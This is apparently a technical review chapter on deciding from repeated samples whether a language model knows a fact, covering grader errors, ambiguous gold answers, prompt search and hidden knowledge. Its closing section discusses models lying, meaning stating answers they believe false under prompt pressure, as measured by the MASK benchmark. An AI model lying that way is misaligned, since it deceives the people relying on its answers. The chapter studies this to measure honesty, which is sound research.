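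The correction assumes that a model without the answer chooses evenly among the options. If the model can rule out two of them, the question still has a 61% chance of landing in the discard band. If the model always picks the same letter, a quarter of its questions still count as answerable. Rotating the options solves this last problem, so the correction and rotation work best together. With three samples in each of four rotations, a model that always picks A gets exactly three out of twelve right, well below 0.40.

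The traditional correction in human testing, which *STEER-ME* (2025) uses, subtracts 1/(K − 1) of a point for each wrong answer, so guessing also earns zero on average. Such penalties are meant to discourage people from guessing, and *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) describes versions that let test-takers skip questions or rule out options one at a time. A model that has to pick a letter and never sees the penalty will guess as before, so the correction changes only the scale of the scores.

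Adding options lowers the average reward for guessing. With ten options, it is 0.1, and GRADE's original thresholds would label 93% of guessed questions unanswerable. But writing nine good wrong answers is hard. Balepur and colleagues found that the extra options in MMLU-Pro, which were written by language models, included implausible ones and left some questions with more than one correct answer.

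### Asking without the options

The most direct remedy is to remove the options. To test repeated attempts at visual mathematics problems, *ProxyThinker* (2025) kept only the 114 problems that were not multiple choice, so that a model could not pass by guessing. A question such as "What is the capital of Toledo District?" also works just as well without a list of towns to choose from.

Other questions depend on their answer options. "Which of the following statements is true?" has no single answer without the statements, and a question that asks for the best of four treatments may have a better answer that isn't listed. Leaving such questions out changes the mix of subjects. Even when a question can stand alone, the open form tests recall instead of recognition, so the question may change from answerable to unanswerable even if both labels are correct. The open form also loses the exact grading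 that made multiple choice attractive, since the model can word a right answer differently from the gold answer.

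## Open questions and the grading of free-text answers

A multiple-choice grader only has to compare letters. Asked for the capital of Toledo District without any options, a model that knows the answer may write "Punta Gorda", "Punta Gorda Town" or a paragraph about southern Belize with the name somewhere in it. Researchers mainly use three methods to decide which answers count:

- **Exact match** accepts an answer only if it is the same string as the gold answer, usually after removing capital letters, punctuation and articles.
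- **Alias matching** compares the answer with a list of acceptable names. Chat models tend to reply in sentences, so most versions accept any answer that contains one of the names.
- **A judging model** receives the question, the gold answer and the sampled answer, and decides whether the two answers agree.

Exact match, alias matching and a judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions whose judge has three verdicts: correct, incorrect and not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up the questions and revised the judge's instructions. One example in those instructions asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, with the gold answer "Malia and Sasha". A sample reply is "either Malia and Sasha, or Malia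 and Jackie, or Joey and Malia". Exact match rejects this reply. Alias matching accepts it because it contains the gold answer. The judge's instructions class it as not attempted because it doesn't commit to one pair.

Exact match works best when the prompt includes worked examples of the expected format, but even then it can be far too strict. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, graded answers to 301 Natural Questions items by hand. Without worked examples, InstructGPT scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. With 64 worked examples, it scored 33.9% and 75.8%, so exact match still rejected more than half of the model's correct answers.

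### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, the effect on the labels depends on whether those rejections are scattered over many questions or concentrated on a few.

If grading errors are independent and each correct answer has a 5% chance of rejection, a question that the model always gets right passes an all-ten rule only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. Errors are shared if, instead, the alias list for one question in twenty lacks the name that the model always uses. All ten answers to that question then fail, and so would the next hundred. The table gives the share of always-correct questions that would be labelled answerable in each case.

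| Rule | Independent errors, 10 samples | Independent errors, 40 samples | Shared errors, any number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 60% | 13% | 95% |
| At least 80% correct | 99% | over 99.9% | 95% |
| At least one correct | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 95% |

A more lenient threshold removes nearly all the damage from independent errors but does nothing about shared ones. Independent errors are also easier to correct. If the grader rejects a fraction *a* of correct answers and accepts a fraction *b* of wrong ones, a question with a true rate of correct answers *p* has a measured success rate of

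p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

A researcher can solve this for *p* after estimating *a* and *b* from a hand-checked sample. With shared errors, the same correction works for the average over a dataset but not for a single question, because *a* is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest.

Real errors often fall between these extremes. Kamalloo and colleagues give the example of a question about the former name of Beijing. The gold answer is "Peking", and the list omits "Jicheng", an older name that is also correct. A model that answered "Peking" four times and "Jicheng" six times would have an empirical accuracy of 0.4. Although all ten answers would be correct, the question would look borderline, and a discard band would probably remove it.

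A judging model adds some independent error if its verdicts are sampled. Haas and colleagues used this variation to find weak points in the SimpleQA judge by having it grade each answer ten times at a temperature of 2.0, then reading the answers on which its verdicts varied most. Many of these contained extra information, gave a number close to the gold answer, or hedged. Taking the majority of several verdicts reduces this sampling error, but doesn't help when the judge consistently misinterprets the same wording.

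### How often graders are wrong

The pilot by Aijaz and colleagues went from 6 known facts to 30 once they added alternative names to the gold answers. The original answers came from Arabic Wikipedia, so a correct English answer could be marked wrong because the list had no English spelling. Without the added names, drawing more samples would not have corrected the wrong labels.

For the full dataset, Aijaz and colleagues took alternative names (aliases) for 174,310 facts from Wikipedia's redirects and its links between language editions. A language model they did not test wrote more. They then had judging models regrade 1,080 answers from each of four models. The table gives the alias grader's estimated errors as shares of all answers.

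| Model | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3% | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.5% | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 7.2% | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 10.7% | 2.8% | 13.4% |

Most errors were rejections of correct answers, so Aijaz and colleagues conclude that their counts of known facts are, if anything, too low. The total error rates understate the problem, because most answers in this dataset are plainly wrong and easy to reject. The alias grader accepted only 8.5% of Gemma-4-12B's Arabic answers and 12.0% of its English ones. It wrongly rejected answers amounting to 4.5% of the total, so it missed roughly a third of those the judge considered correct.

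The judges also make mistakes. When two of them graded the same answers from Llama and Gemma, they disagreed on 4.1% to 5.5% of them. Before weighting, the alias grader disagreed with its judge on 8.3% of the sampled Llama answers and 12.2% of the Gemma answers, so the judges' mistakes could account for a good part of the alias grader's apparent error.

Long outputs create the opposite risk. In 19.7% of its samples, Qwen3.6 ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning, and the grader searched the unfinished reasoning as if it were the answer. A name that appeared in the reasoning but might not have been the final answer could therefore count as correct. This may be one reason that Qwen3.6 has the highest rate of wrong answers accepted.

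Shared errors can also affect comparisons between models. All five models were graded against the same aliases, so a missing alias can make a fact look unknown to all of them. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the large overlap between the models' unknown sets could come from the alias list rather than from the models.

#### String matching on TriviaQA and Natural Questions

To justify their string match, Cheng and colleagues cite agreement with human graders of about 90% on TriviaQA and over 80% on Natural Questions. Both figures come from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), in which Wang, Cheng and colleagues hand-graded answers from five systems. Agreement ranged from 89.8% to 92.3% on TriviaQA and from 80.3% to 89.7% on Natural Questions. None of the five systems was Llama-2-7b-chat, the model for which Cheng and colleagues labelled questions.

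In nearly all the disagreements, people accepted an answer that string matching rejected. On TriviaQA, people accepted 90.2% of GPT-4's answers and string matching accepted 82.1%. On Natural Questions, the figures were 78.8% and 61.8%. Together with the agreement rates, these figures imply that string matching rejected about 9% of GPT-4's correct answers on TriviaQA and 22% on Natural Questions, and accepted very few wrong ones.

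With a 9% rejection rate and a rule that requires ten correct answers out of ten, fewer than 40% of the questions that the model always gets right would pass if grading errors were independent across samples, compared with about 91% if the errors were entirely shared across samples of the same question. An agreement rate alone doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, and neither study graded repeated samples of the same question by hand.

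Cheng and colleagues labelled 45.05% of their TriviaQA test questions as known but only 24.65% of those from Natural Questions, and inferred that Natural Questions is harder. It probably is, but part of the gap could come from the grader missing more correct answers on Natural Questions.

#### Judging models

Language-model judges handle differences in wording much better than string matching does. Kamalloo and colleagues collected 493 answers that people had accepted but exact match had rejected. A judge based on InstructGPT wrongly rejected 149 of them, and one based on GPT-4 rejected 137. But the InstructGPT judge accepted 30 long answers that people had marked wrong and that contained unsupported claims, while the GPT-4 judge accepted nine such answers.

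Newer judges still make mistakes. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) compares automatic and human grading on 455 TriviaQA questions, with ambiguous and outdated ones already removed. The automatic grader first looked for the gold answer in the reply and, if it found no match, asked Gemini 3 Flash whether the answers were equivalent. It marked 36.9% of Ministral 3 8B's answers wrong, while human graders marked 23.7% wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 7.5% and 4.4%. For each model, at least a third of the answers that the automatic grader rejected were therefore correct.

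The choice of grader also changed which detector looked better. One detector used the probability that Ministral had assigned to its own answer, and another used a version of P(True). With the automatic labels, answer probability had the higher AUC, 0.864 compared with 0.807 for P(True). With the human labels, P(True) was slightly ahead, with 0.895 compared with 0.880.

### Refusals, hedges and requests for clarification

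Most labelling rules count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a cautious model can look ignorant. Suppose a model answers the Toledo question with "Punta Gorda" four times and "I don't know" six times. Its empirical accuracy is 0.4, although it never gave a wrong answer. Leaving out the refusals would raise the accuracy to 1.0, but with only four samples.

Haas and colleagues' results show how much caution can affect a score. Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% of SimpleQA Verified correctly and GPT-4o answered 34.4%, but Claude attempted only 35.5% of the questions, while GPT-4o attempted 97.0%. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude got 54.1% right and GPT-4o 35.5%. The second comparison favours Claude because it leaves out the questions Claude did not attempt, presumably those it was less confident about. Neither comparison shows how many of those questions Claude could have answered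 correctly.

Caution can also vary by language within one model. For Llama-3.1, Aijaz and colleagues found hedging on 51.5% of the Arabic facts labelled unknown but only 5.0% of the English ones. The figures were 70.1% and 21.4% for Qwen3.6, and 5.5% and 0.1% for Gemma-4-12B. A fact counts as hedged if any of its eight samples contains a hedge, so these figures overstate how often individual answers hedge. If every sample were equally likely to hedge, a rate of about 9% per sample would produce Llama's 51.5%.

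Their grader rejects any answer that contains one of 13 hedging phrases in English or Arabic, even if it also contains the gold answer. They searched all the hedged answers for gold answers and found that counting the matches as correct would change the label of at most 0.21% of unknown facts in the group with the most hedging, and at most 0.004% in every other group.

That is good evidence that the rule itself creates few false "unknown" labels, but weaker evidence for the broader claim that the models encode few facts that they don't output. If a model answers only "I don't know", the audit finds no gold answer, even if the model would have produced it when prompted to guess.

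Graders also disagree about answers that hedge but still commit. Haas and colleagues instruct their judge to accept a reply in which the model says that most people would name Malia and Sasha as Barack Obama's children, but that it isn't sure. A rule that rejects every hedge would mark the same reply wrong. For labels about knowledge, accepting it seems better, since the reply gives the right names and no others.

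Some models respond with a request for clarification instead of an answer. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) counts these requests in three small models, with 32 samples per question. The grader, which uses approximate string matching, marks them incorrect. They make up at most 1.35% of answers on TriviaQA. On PopQA, a set of questions about less famous people and things, they make up 21.7% of answers from Llama-3.2-3b, 15.6% from Qwen-2.5-3b and 4.0% from Gemma-2-2b. A detector trained on TriviaQA therefore has few training examples of this kind of "incorrect" answer, which may account for part of any drop in its score on PopQA.

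Even rare requests for clarification can affect many labels under a strict rule. On the TriviaQA test set, only 0.96% of Llama-3.2-3b's answers contained such a request, but these answers were spread over 176 of the 2,000 questions. A rule requiring every sample to be correct would fail all 176 questions, nearly 9% of the set, even if every other answer was right. A majority rule would hardly be affected.

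The simplest remedy is to ask for a best guess, as the prompts for *ECUAS$_n$* do, and to record any refusals separately. This reveals more of what a model can produce, but it also leads to more lucky guesses. The label also describes the model under that prompt, and people may use the model differently.

### Faults in questions and gold answers

Better matching can't fix an ambiguous question or a wrong gold answer. Kamalloo and colleagues classified 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. About half were rejected because of equivalent wording, 20.6% because the question had several right answers, 15.0% because of differences in detail (such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960"), and 14% because the question was ambiguous or the gold answer was incorrect. Models used as judges solved most of the wording problems but did little better than exact match on the last group.

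**Ambiguous questions.** Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separate uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer. If *d* stands for one possible meaning, the probability of answer *a* to question *q* is

P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) P(d | q), summed over the meanings d.

Their example is "Where does the new fallout game take place?", which depends on which game in the series is the new one. Suppose a model can give the correct setting for either of two games when the game is named, and answers this question about each game half the time. If the gold answer covers only one game, the success rate is 0.5, and the question will seldom pass a threshold of eight out of ten. If the model always answers about the game that the gold answer leaves out, every sample fails, even though the model can give the correct setting for both.

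Cole and colleagues cite an earlier finding that over half of the questions in the open version of Natural Questions are underspecified. These questions are also hard to filter out automatically. The best method they tried identified ambiguity with 58% accuracy on a set where always guessing "ambiguous" would have scored 53%.

Some questions ask for any member of a set, such as an example of a government monopoly in the United States, and the list of gold answers may be incomplete. To fill such gaps, *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) pooled the original gold answers with the answers from every system it tested, then checked each candidate by hand against Wikipedia and other sources. This method finds a missing answer only if one of the tested systems gave it, so a new model may still produce a correct answer that nobody has checked.

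**Outdated answers.** *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) found a question in the WebQSP dataset that asks who is president of Peru "now" and has Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as its gold answer. A model with current knowledge fails this question every time, while one with old knowledge can pass. Wang, Cheng and colleagues removed 16% of their Natural Questions items and 3% of their TriviaQA items because the answers change over time or the gold answers were badly flawed.

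Some gold answers are wrong. In WebQSP, the gold answer to a question about where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005", which no sensible answer can match. A plausible but wrong gold answer is more harmful, because a model that has learned the same mistake will be labelled as knowing the fact. A judge is unlikely to catch either kind of error if it is instructed to treat the gold answer as correct.

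Even SimpleQA had such faults, although Wei and colleagues designed each question to have a single, indisputable answer. After removing duplicates and balancing the topics, Haas and colleagues checked 1,218 of the questions against several sources. They dropped 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. The rate for SimpleQA as a whole is probably lower, because they had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong when choosing which to keep, and a faulty gold answer can cause all three to be marked wrong.

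They also replaced many exact numbers with ranges. The gold answer for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 is 8,282, and the original judge marked 8,333 incorrect, but the new range of 8,199 to 8,365 includes it. Adding ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the remaining questions from 56.5 to 58.4, on a measure that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over those attempted. Setting the width of a range means deciding how precise knowledge has to be, so the width is another threshold in the labelling rule.

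Aijaz and colleagues had fewer problems with their gold answers, which a language model had written from Wikipedia articles. A judging model compared 1,500 of them with the sentences they came from and found no contradictions, though 12.1% of the sentences didn't contain enough information to settle the question. This check could not detect errors in the Wikipedia articles themselves.

When hand-checking is limited, it is best to start with questions for which every sample gives the same rejected answer. Missing aliases and outdated or wrong gold answers tend to produce this pattern, as does a false answer to which the model assigns high probability. The 500 consistently wrong questions that Wang, Liang and colleagues collected for GRADE fit this pattern. Unless someone checks the gold answers in such a set, a detector may fail on it partly because some of the model's answers were right.

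## Whether the label shows that the model knows

Even with no sampling noise and a perfect grader, a researcher would learn only each question's exact success rate under one labelling rule. Most papers go further, taking a high rate to mean that the model knows the answer and a rate near zero to mean that it doesn't. Both conclusions need extra premises, which more samples of the same kind can't establish.

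### From "nearly always correct" to "knows"

The first inference goes like this:

1. The grader marked nearly all of the sampled answers correct.
2. So the model nearly always gives the right answer to this question under this prompt.
3. A model does that only if it has learned the fact, or a sound method for working it out.
4. A model that has learned a fact can also use it when the question takes another form.
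5. So the model knows the answer.

Premises 3 and 4 can both be false when 2 is certain.

A lucky fixed guess is a counterexample to premise 3. A model that has learned nothing about 1,000 obscure people might give "London" as the birthplace of each. If 80 of them were born there, the model gets those 80 questions right in ten samples out of ten, and a thousand samples would also all be correct. Always picking option A has the same effect in multiple-choice tests. One check is to ask about an invented person. If the model still answers "London", its answer didn't depend on who the person was.

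Researchers can also avoid questions that are easy to guess. For this reason, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses only questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. But one of its questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, and a model can get "Volvo" from the question. Aijaz and colleagues guard against this by never accepting a gold answer that appears in the question, a rule that affects 4,070 of their Arabic questions and 876 of their English ones. Under this rule, a model that knows the answer may get no credit.

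A model can also use wrong reasoning and still get the right answer every time it is asked a question. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. Crossing out the two threes in 13/39 gives 1/9, but the answer is 1/3. A model with this habit would pass any threshold on the first question, and the error would show only on other questions of the same type.

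Facts are less clear-cut, because a model may infer an answer it never stored, which counts as knowing only if the inference is sound and not just an educated guess. Calderon and colleagues classify such cases separately as "inference without encoding", meaning that the model can't complete the fact in its original context but can answer questions about it after reasoning. They consider these answers less reliable.

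Premise 4 fails when a model can recall a fact for only one wording of the question. Calderon and colleagues give an example: a model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which band played its first gig there. Across 13 models, these reverse questions were harder than direct ones. When the models picked the answer from a list, they did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, so the problem seems to be recall.

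Testing several wordings, in both directions, therefore makes the first inference much safer. It also makes a lucky guess less likely to pass, since a guess that works in one direction ("Oasis") doesn't help in the other. If the answer is hard to guess and the model consistently gets it right across wordings, it is reasonable to say that the model knows it.

### From "never correct" to "does not know"

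The second inference needs stronger premises:

1. The grader marked none of the n sampled answers correct.
2. So the success rate is close to zero.
3. If it is close to zero under this prompt, temperature and reasoning mode, it is close to zero under any others.
4. A model that can't produce the answer under any settings hasn't stored it.
5. So the model does not know the answer.

Premise 2 is weak with few samples, since ten wrong answers are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Low rates matter because they can be evidence of learning. If a question has a thousand plausible answers, a random guess is right with probability 0.001, so a model with a success rate of 0.05 does fifty times better than guessing. Yet ten samples from that model would all be wrong 60% of the time.

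#### The best prompt for each fact

One response to premise 3 is to search for the wording that works best. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the knowledge boundary this way. A wording of the question passes if the model gives the answer with a probability above 0.5. A fact is "prompt-agnostic" if every wording passes, "unanswerable" if none does, and "prompt-sensitive" otherwise. Only unanswerable facts lie outside the boundary.

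Trying every wording is impossible, so the search starts from the original question and adjusts it step by step to make the gold answer more probable. Two penalties limit the search. One grows as the model's internal representation of the prompt moves away from that of the original question, and the other grows if the prompt stops corresponding to real words. The table gives the share of facts that each of three approaches drew out.

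| Facts and model | One wording | Any of several wordings | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts (PARAREL), Llama 2 7B | 34.4% | 54.8% | 71.4% |
| True facts (PARAREL), GPT-2 | 9.3% | 18.2% | 47.7% |
| True facts (KAssess), Llama 2 7B | 23.7% | 50.0% | 69.8% |
| False facts (CounterFact), Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| False facts (CounterFact), GPT-2 | 1.1% | 3.0% | 2.8% |

The middle column is enough to undermine premise 3. On KAssess, when Llama 2 failed on one wording, it succeeded on another about a third of the time.

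The last column is harder to interpret, because the search uses the gold answer and may add a hint to the prompt. For the prompt "Isatis tinctoria is a source of", with the answer "indigo", it produced "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye". A model with no knowledge of the plant could guess indigo from that. Human checkers judged that only 80.5% to 86.2% of the new prompts, depending on the model, kept the original meaning.

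The false facts are a control for this problem, because a search that could extract any answer would extract false ones too. The search rarely did. AutoPrompt, an older search method without the same constraints, got Llama 2 to produce 88% of the false facts. The control is only partly reassuring, because a false statement about a familiar subject has to compete with the true answer, whereas a hint about an unfamiliar plant has little to compete with. Yin and colleagues also tested artificial biological facts, and the search extracted none of them.

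The claim that a model does not know an answer is much better supported if even the best prompt found by a search fails to produce it, although the search may have missed a prompt that works. This test suits a researcher who wants to find out whether a fact is new to a model before training. It is less suitable for refusal training, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't search for the prompt that produces it.

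Calderon and colleagues test for stored facts without optimising anything, by giving a model the original Wikipedia text up to the answer. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, completed 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts. When asked about the facts in questions, without reasoning, the same models failed to recall 25% to 33% of them. The gap was widest for obscure facts. Frontier models completed almost as many obscure facts as popular ones, within a few percentage points, but often recalled over 25 points fewer of the obscure ones when questioned. A passage of about a hundred words can also make an answer easier to infer, which the researchers tried to prevent by having a language model choose only facts that would be hard to guess.

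#### Temperature

Lowering the temperature can be enough to produce a string of wrong answers. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.2 at temperature 1, and a single wrong answer has the remaining 0.8. The chance that ten samples are all wrong is 11% at temperature 1, 27% at 0.7 and 91% at 0.3. If the right answer has a probability above one half at temperature 1, lowering the temperature makes a perfect score more likely.

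The same thing happens in real data. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 3B four attempts at each of 1,000 school mathematics problems. The model failed every attempt on 67 problems at temperature 0.7 and on 82 at temperature 0.3.

#### Reasoning before the answer

Recalling the capital of Toledo District takes no calculation, so it isn't obvious that reasoning should help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking to Recall* with three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the stored knowledge was the same with and without reasoning. They drew up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions, half from SimpleQA Verified and half from EntityQuestions. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer for every model on both sets. It nearly doubled that share in some cases, including Qwen3-32B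 on SimpleQA Verified.

Breaking questions into steps doesn't seem to be the explanation. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one fact, and the more complex ones did not clearly benefit more. In further experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gekhman and colleagues found evidence for two other mechanisms.

The first is extra computation. They replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then let the model answer. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Using the sentence only once helped less, so the gain came partly from the length. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then declined.

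The second mechanism is that related facts help the model find the right one. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave the answer away, and put the rest in a prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain. However, the model may invent related facts, and reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

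Reasoning also raised accuracy on a single try, and meaningless filler helped too. If reasoning made a model's guesses more varied, that would raise the chance of at least one correct answer in 100 tries, but it can't easily explain these two results. So at least some of these answers were stored and hard to retrieve.

Even a label from a reasoning model isn't final. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four such models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. It concludes that by default the models don't reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that further training can improve this reasoning.

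#### Problems that six samples never solved

Zhou and colleagues go further in arguing that a model may be able to answer a question even when none of its sampled answers are correct. They gave four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters 1,000 questions each from GSM8K, MATH and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. They drew six samples per question at temperature 0.7, then tried six deterministic runs on the questions for which no sample was correct.

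One of these runs was ordinary greedy decoding. The other five also decoded greedily, but only after replacing the activation at the last token of the prompt in the model's 26th layer. The five replacements were zeros, two kinds of random vector, a shuffled copy of the original activation, and the activation of the token that opens the text. On GSM8K and MATH, the six runs together solved between 10.3% and 22.9% of the problems that no sample had solved.

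Zhou and colleagues accept that nobody uses the altered models, and they don't claim that the unaltered model would reach these answers in normal use. Greedy decoding is the only one of the six methods that leaves the model unaltered, and it solved at most 5.9% of the previously unsolved problems.

A more serious difficulty is that any six further attempts would solve some of these problems. Six wrong answers are compatible with a success rate as high as 39%. The natural control is therefore six more ordinary samples, and the paper doesn't report one. But an appendix counts the problems still unsolved after seven and eight samples, which allows a partial comparison. These are the totals for the four models on GSM8K:

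| Further attempts at 246 unsolved problems | Solved |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding alone | 6 |
| Two more ordinary samples | 28 |
| Greedy decoding and two altered runs | 32 |
| Greedy decoding and five altered runs | 48 |

The two extra samples solved 15 and 13 problems. Four more would need to solve only five each to match the full set of deterministic runs, so six ordinary samples would probably have done at least as well.

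The paper's own direct comparison supports this. Zhou and colleagues replaced one sample with an altered run, keeping the total number of attempts the same. On average, this left 1.66 fewer questions unsolved per thousand. It had no net benefit on four of the eight combinations of model and mathematics benchmark.

Their worked examples don't support the case much either. Greedy decoding on the unaltered model solved two of the three. In the third, a GSM8K problem about hourly wages of $10 to $12, the gold answer is a difference of $20, which doesn't follow from the figures in the question. Two altered runs "solved" it by arriving at $20 through reasoning that was wrong, or at least not supported by the question.

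The study is still a good warning against treating six failures as proof that a model can't solve a problem. It gives little reason to think that altering activations reveals a kind of ability that more sampling would miss.

#### Missing facts or hidden ones

Aijaz and colleagues argue the opposite, that facts labelled unknown really are missing from the model. As evidence, they report that for 91% to 98% of the unknown facts, depending on the model, none of eight samples gave the gold answer, and that a detector using the model's internal state could separate unknown facts from known ones.

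The first follows largely from their definition of an unknown fact. The detector shows that the model is in a different state when it is about to fail. But the model could be in that state because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact and can't retrieve it, and either would look different from successful recall. Aijaz and colleagues add that the distinction makes no practical difference if the model never produces the answer.

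For some facts, though, the correct answer does come out under other settings. Turning on reasoning raised Gemma-4-12B's known share of Arabic facts from 6.5% to 9.0%, a relative gain of 38% with no new training. Switching gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort raised its known share of Arabic facts from 11.5% to 16.1%. High effort used about 20 times as many reasoning tokens, however, and 16.4% of the Arabic questions had no usable label at that setting.

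Despite these gains, 78.9% of the Arabic facts were still unknown to Gemma-4-12B with reasoning on. This result differs from that of *Thinking to Recall* partly because the measures differ. Finding one correct answer in 100 tries is far easier than getting six out of eight right. The Arabic facts are also very obscure, so a larger share of them may be truly absent from the model.

*Inside-Out* tests premise 4 directly, by looking for answers that a model has stored but doesn't produce. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given method of scoring answers,

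K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

In the Volvo B58 example with Gemma 2 9B, there were two correct candidate answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, such as "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. This gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's probability of generating each answer ranked the correct one higher in only three pairs, because "BMW" had a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. A linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations ranked the correct answer higher in all eight. Knowledge is "hidden" in this sense when a score based on internal activations ranks answers better than any score based on the model's output probabilities.

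The researchers drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The internal score beat the best output-based score by 40% on average, with gains ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list of candidates, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions. So for about a sixth of the questions the model never answered correctly, the classifier could still pick out the right answer from the model's activations.

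Chance alone probably doesn't explain how often the gold answer ranked first. A random score would put it first one time in six only if there were about five wrong candidates per question, and a thousand samples at temperature 1 probably produced many more than that for most questions.

Another possibility is that the classifier picked the gold answer because it was the only candidate the model hadn't written. Its training should have discouraged this, because the correct answers in the training data were the model's own greedy answers and the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling. A classifier that relied on how typical an answer was for the model would have learned to prefer typical ones.

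Whether the model knew the answer depends on what "know" means. The model recognised an answer that someone else supplied, and only through a classifier that the researchers had trained. For a user, the model doesn't know a fact if it fails to produce it in 1,000 attempts. But those failures aren't enough for someone who needs to be sure that a model holds no sensitive information, because a different prompt or further training might lead the model to produce the fact.

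### Stable wrong answers

A model can give the same wrong answer every time. It may have learned a common misconception, confused two things with similar names, or settled on a default guess. Wang and colleagues tested GRADE and three other detectors on their 500 questions of this kind:

| Detector | What it uses | Flagged as unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Agreement between samples | 0.0% |
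| P-entropy | Spread of the probabilities at each token | 32.8% |
| Align-P | Activations before the answer | 67.5% |
| GRADE | Gradients compared with activations | 72.6% |

Self-consistency had to score zero, because perfect agreement was the condition for including a question.

GRADE calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make the model more certain of its next word or more likely to give its own answer. For each layer, it then compares the number of independent directions in that change with the number in the activations, and a small trained network turns the results into a prediction. The idea is that a question outside the model's knowledge calls for a different pattern of changes from one within it.

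The 72.6% is hard to interpret because every question in the set is unanswerable, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. The test can't measure how often GRADE also flags questions that the model answers correctly every time, and the usefulness of its flags depends on this rate. Suppose that one in five of a model's stable answers is wrong. If GRADE flags 20% of the correct ones, about 48% of its flags are right. If it flags 60% of them, only 23% are right, which is hardly better than flagging at random. Adding 500 questions with stable correct answers would make it possible to measure the false-alarm rate.

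The lead over Align-P is also small, about 25 questions out of 500, and could be due to chance.

Any such detector may be unable to catch a false statement that was common in the training data, because a model could store and recall it just as it does a true one. The model's internal state would then give no sign of the error, and only an outside source could reveal it.

### Consistency, belief and knowledge

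These cases call for three separate words. A model is consistent if it gives the same answer each time. It has a belief, in a purely behavioural sense, if it gives that answer across different wordings and relies on it in related questions, when nothing in the prompt favours another answer. It knows the answer if the belief is also true, and not by luck. Applied to the Toledo question, the words come apart:

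| Answers with no pressure in the prompt | Consistent | Belief | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Punta Gorda" under every wording | Yes | Yes, true | Probably |
| "Belmopan" under every wording | Yes | Yes, false | No |
| "Punta Gorda" for one wording, "Belmopan" for another | Only within a wording | Unclear | Partial at best |
| A different town each time | No | None | No |

Repeated sampling gives the second and fourth rows the same label, since both have an empirical accuracy of zero or close to it. That may be fine for deciding when a model should refuse, but it causes trouble when an evaluator wants to call a false answer a lie.

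Lying is stating what one believes to be false. A model that believes the capital of Belize's Toledo District is Belmopan and says so is mistaken, but not lying. If it gave the correct answer, "Punta Gorda", only because the prompt rewarded it, the model would be lying. The gold answer therefore can't show which statements are lies, and an evaluator needs to know what the model says when it has no reason to say anything else.

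Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built *The MASK Benchmark* around this distinction. They argue that many benchmarks that claim to measure honesty actually measure accuracy. Their benchmark first elicits a model's belief, then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure to lie. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, which a test based only on gold answers would not have shown.

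This approach works best when the belief is stable. A model might answer "Punta Gorda" seven times in ten and "Belmopan" three times. If an evaluator asks it once without pressure and once with pressure, the two answers will differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time even if the pressure has no effect, and each difference would look like a lie. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by sampling several answers under each condition and looking for a change in the proportions, or by testing only questions on which the unpressured answers all agree.

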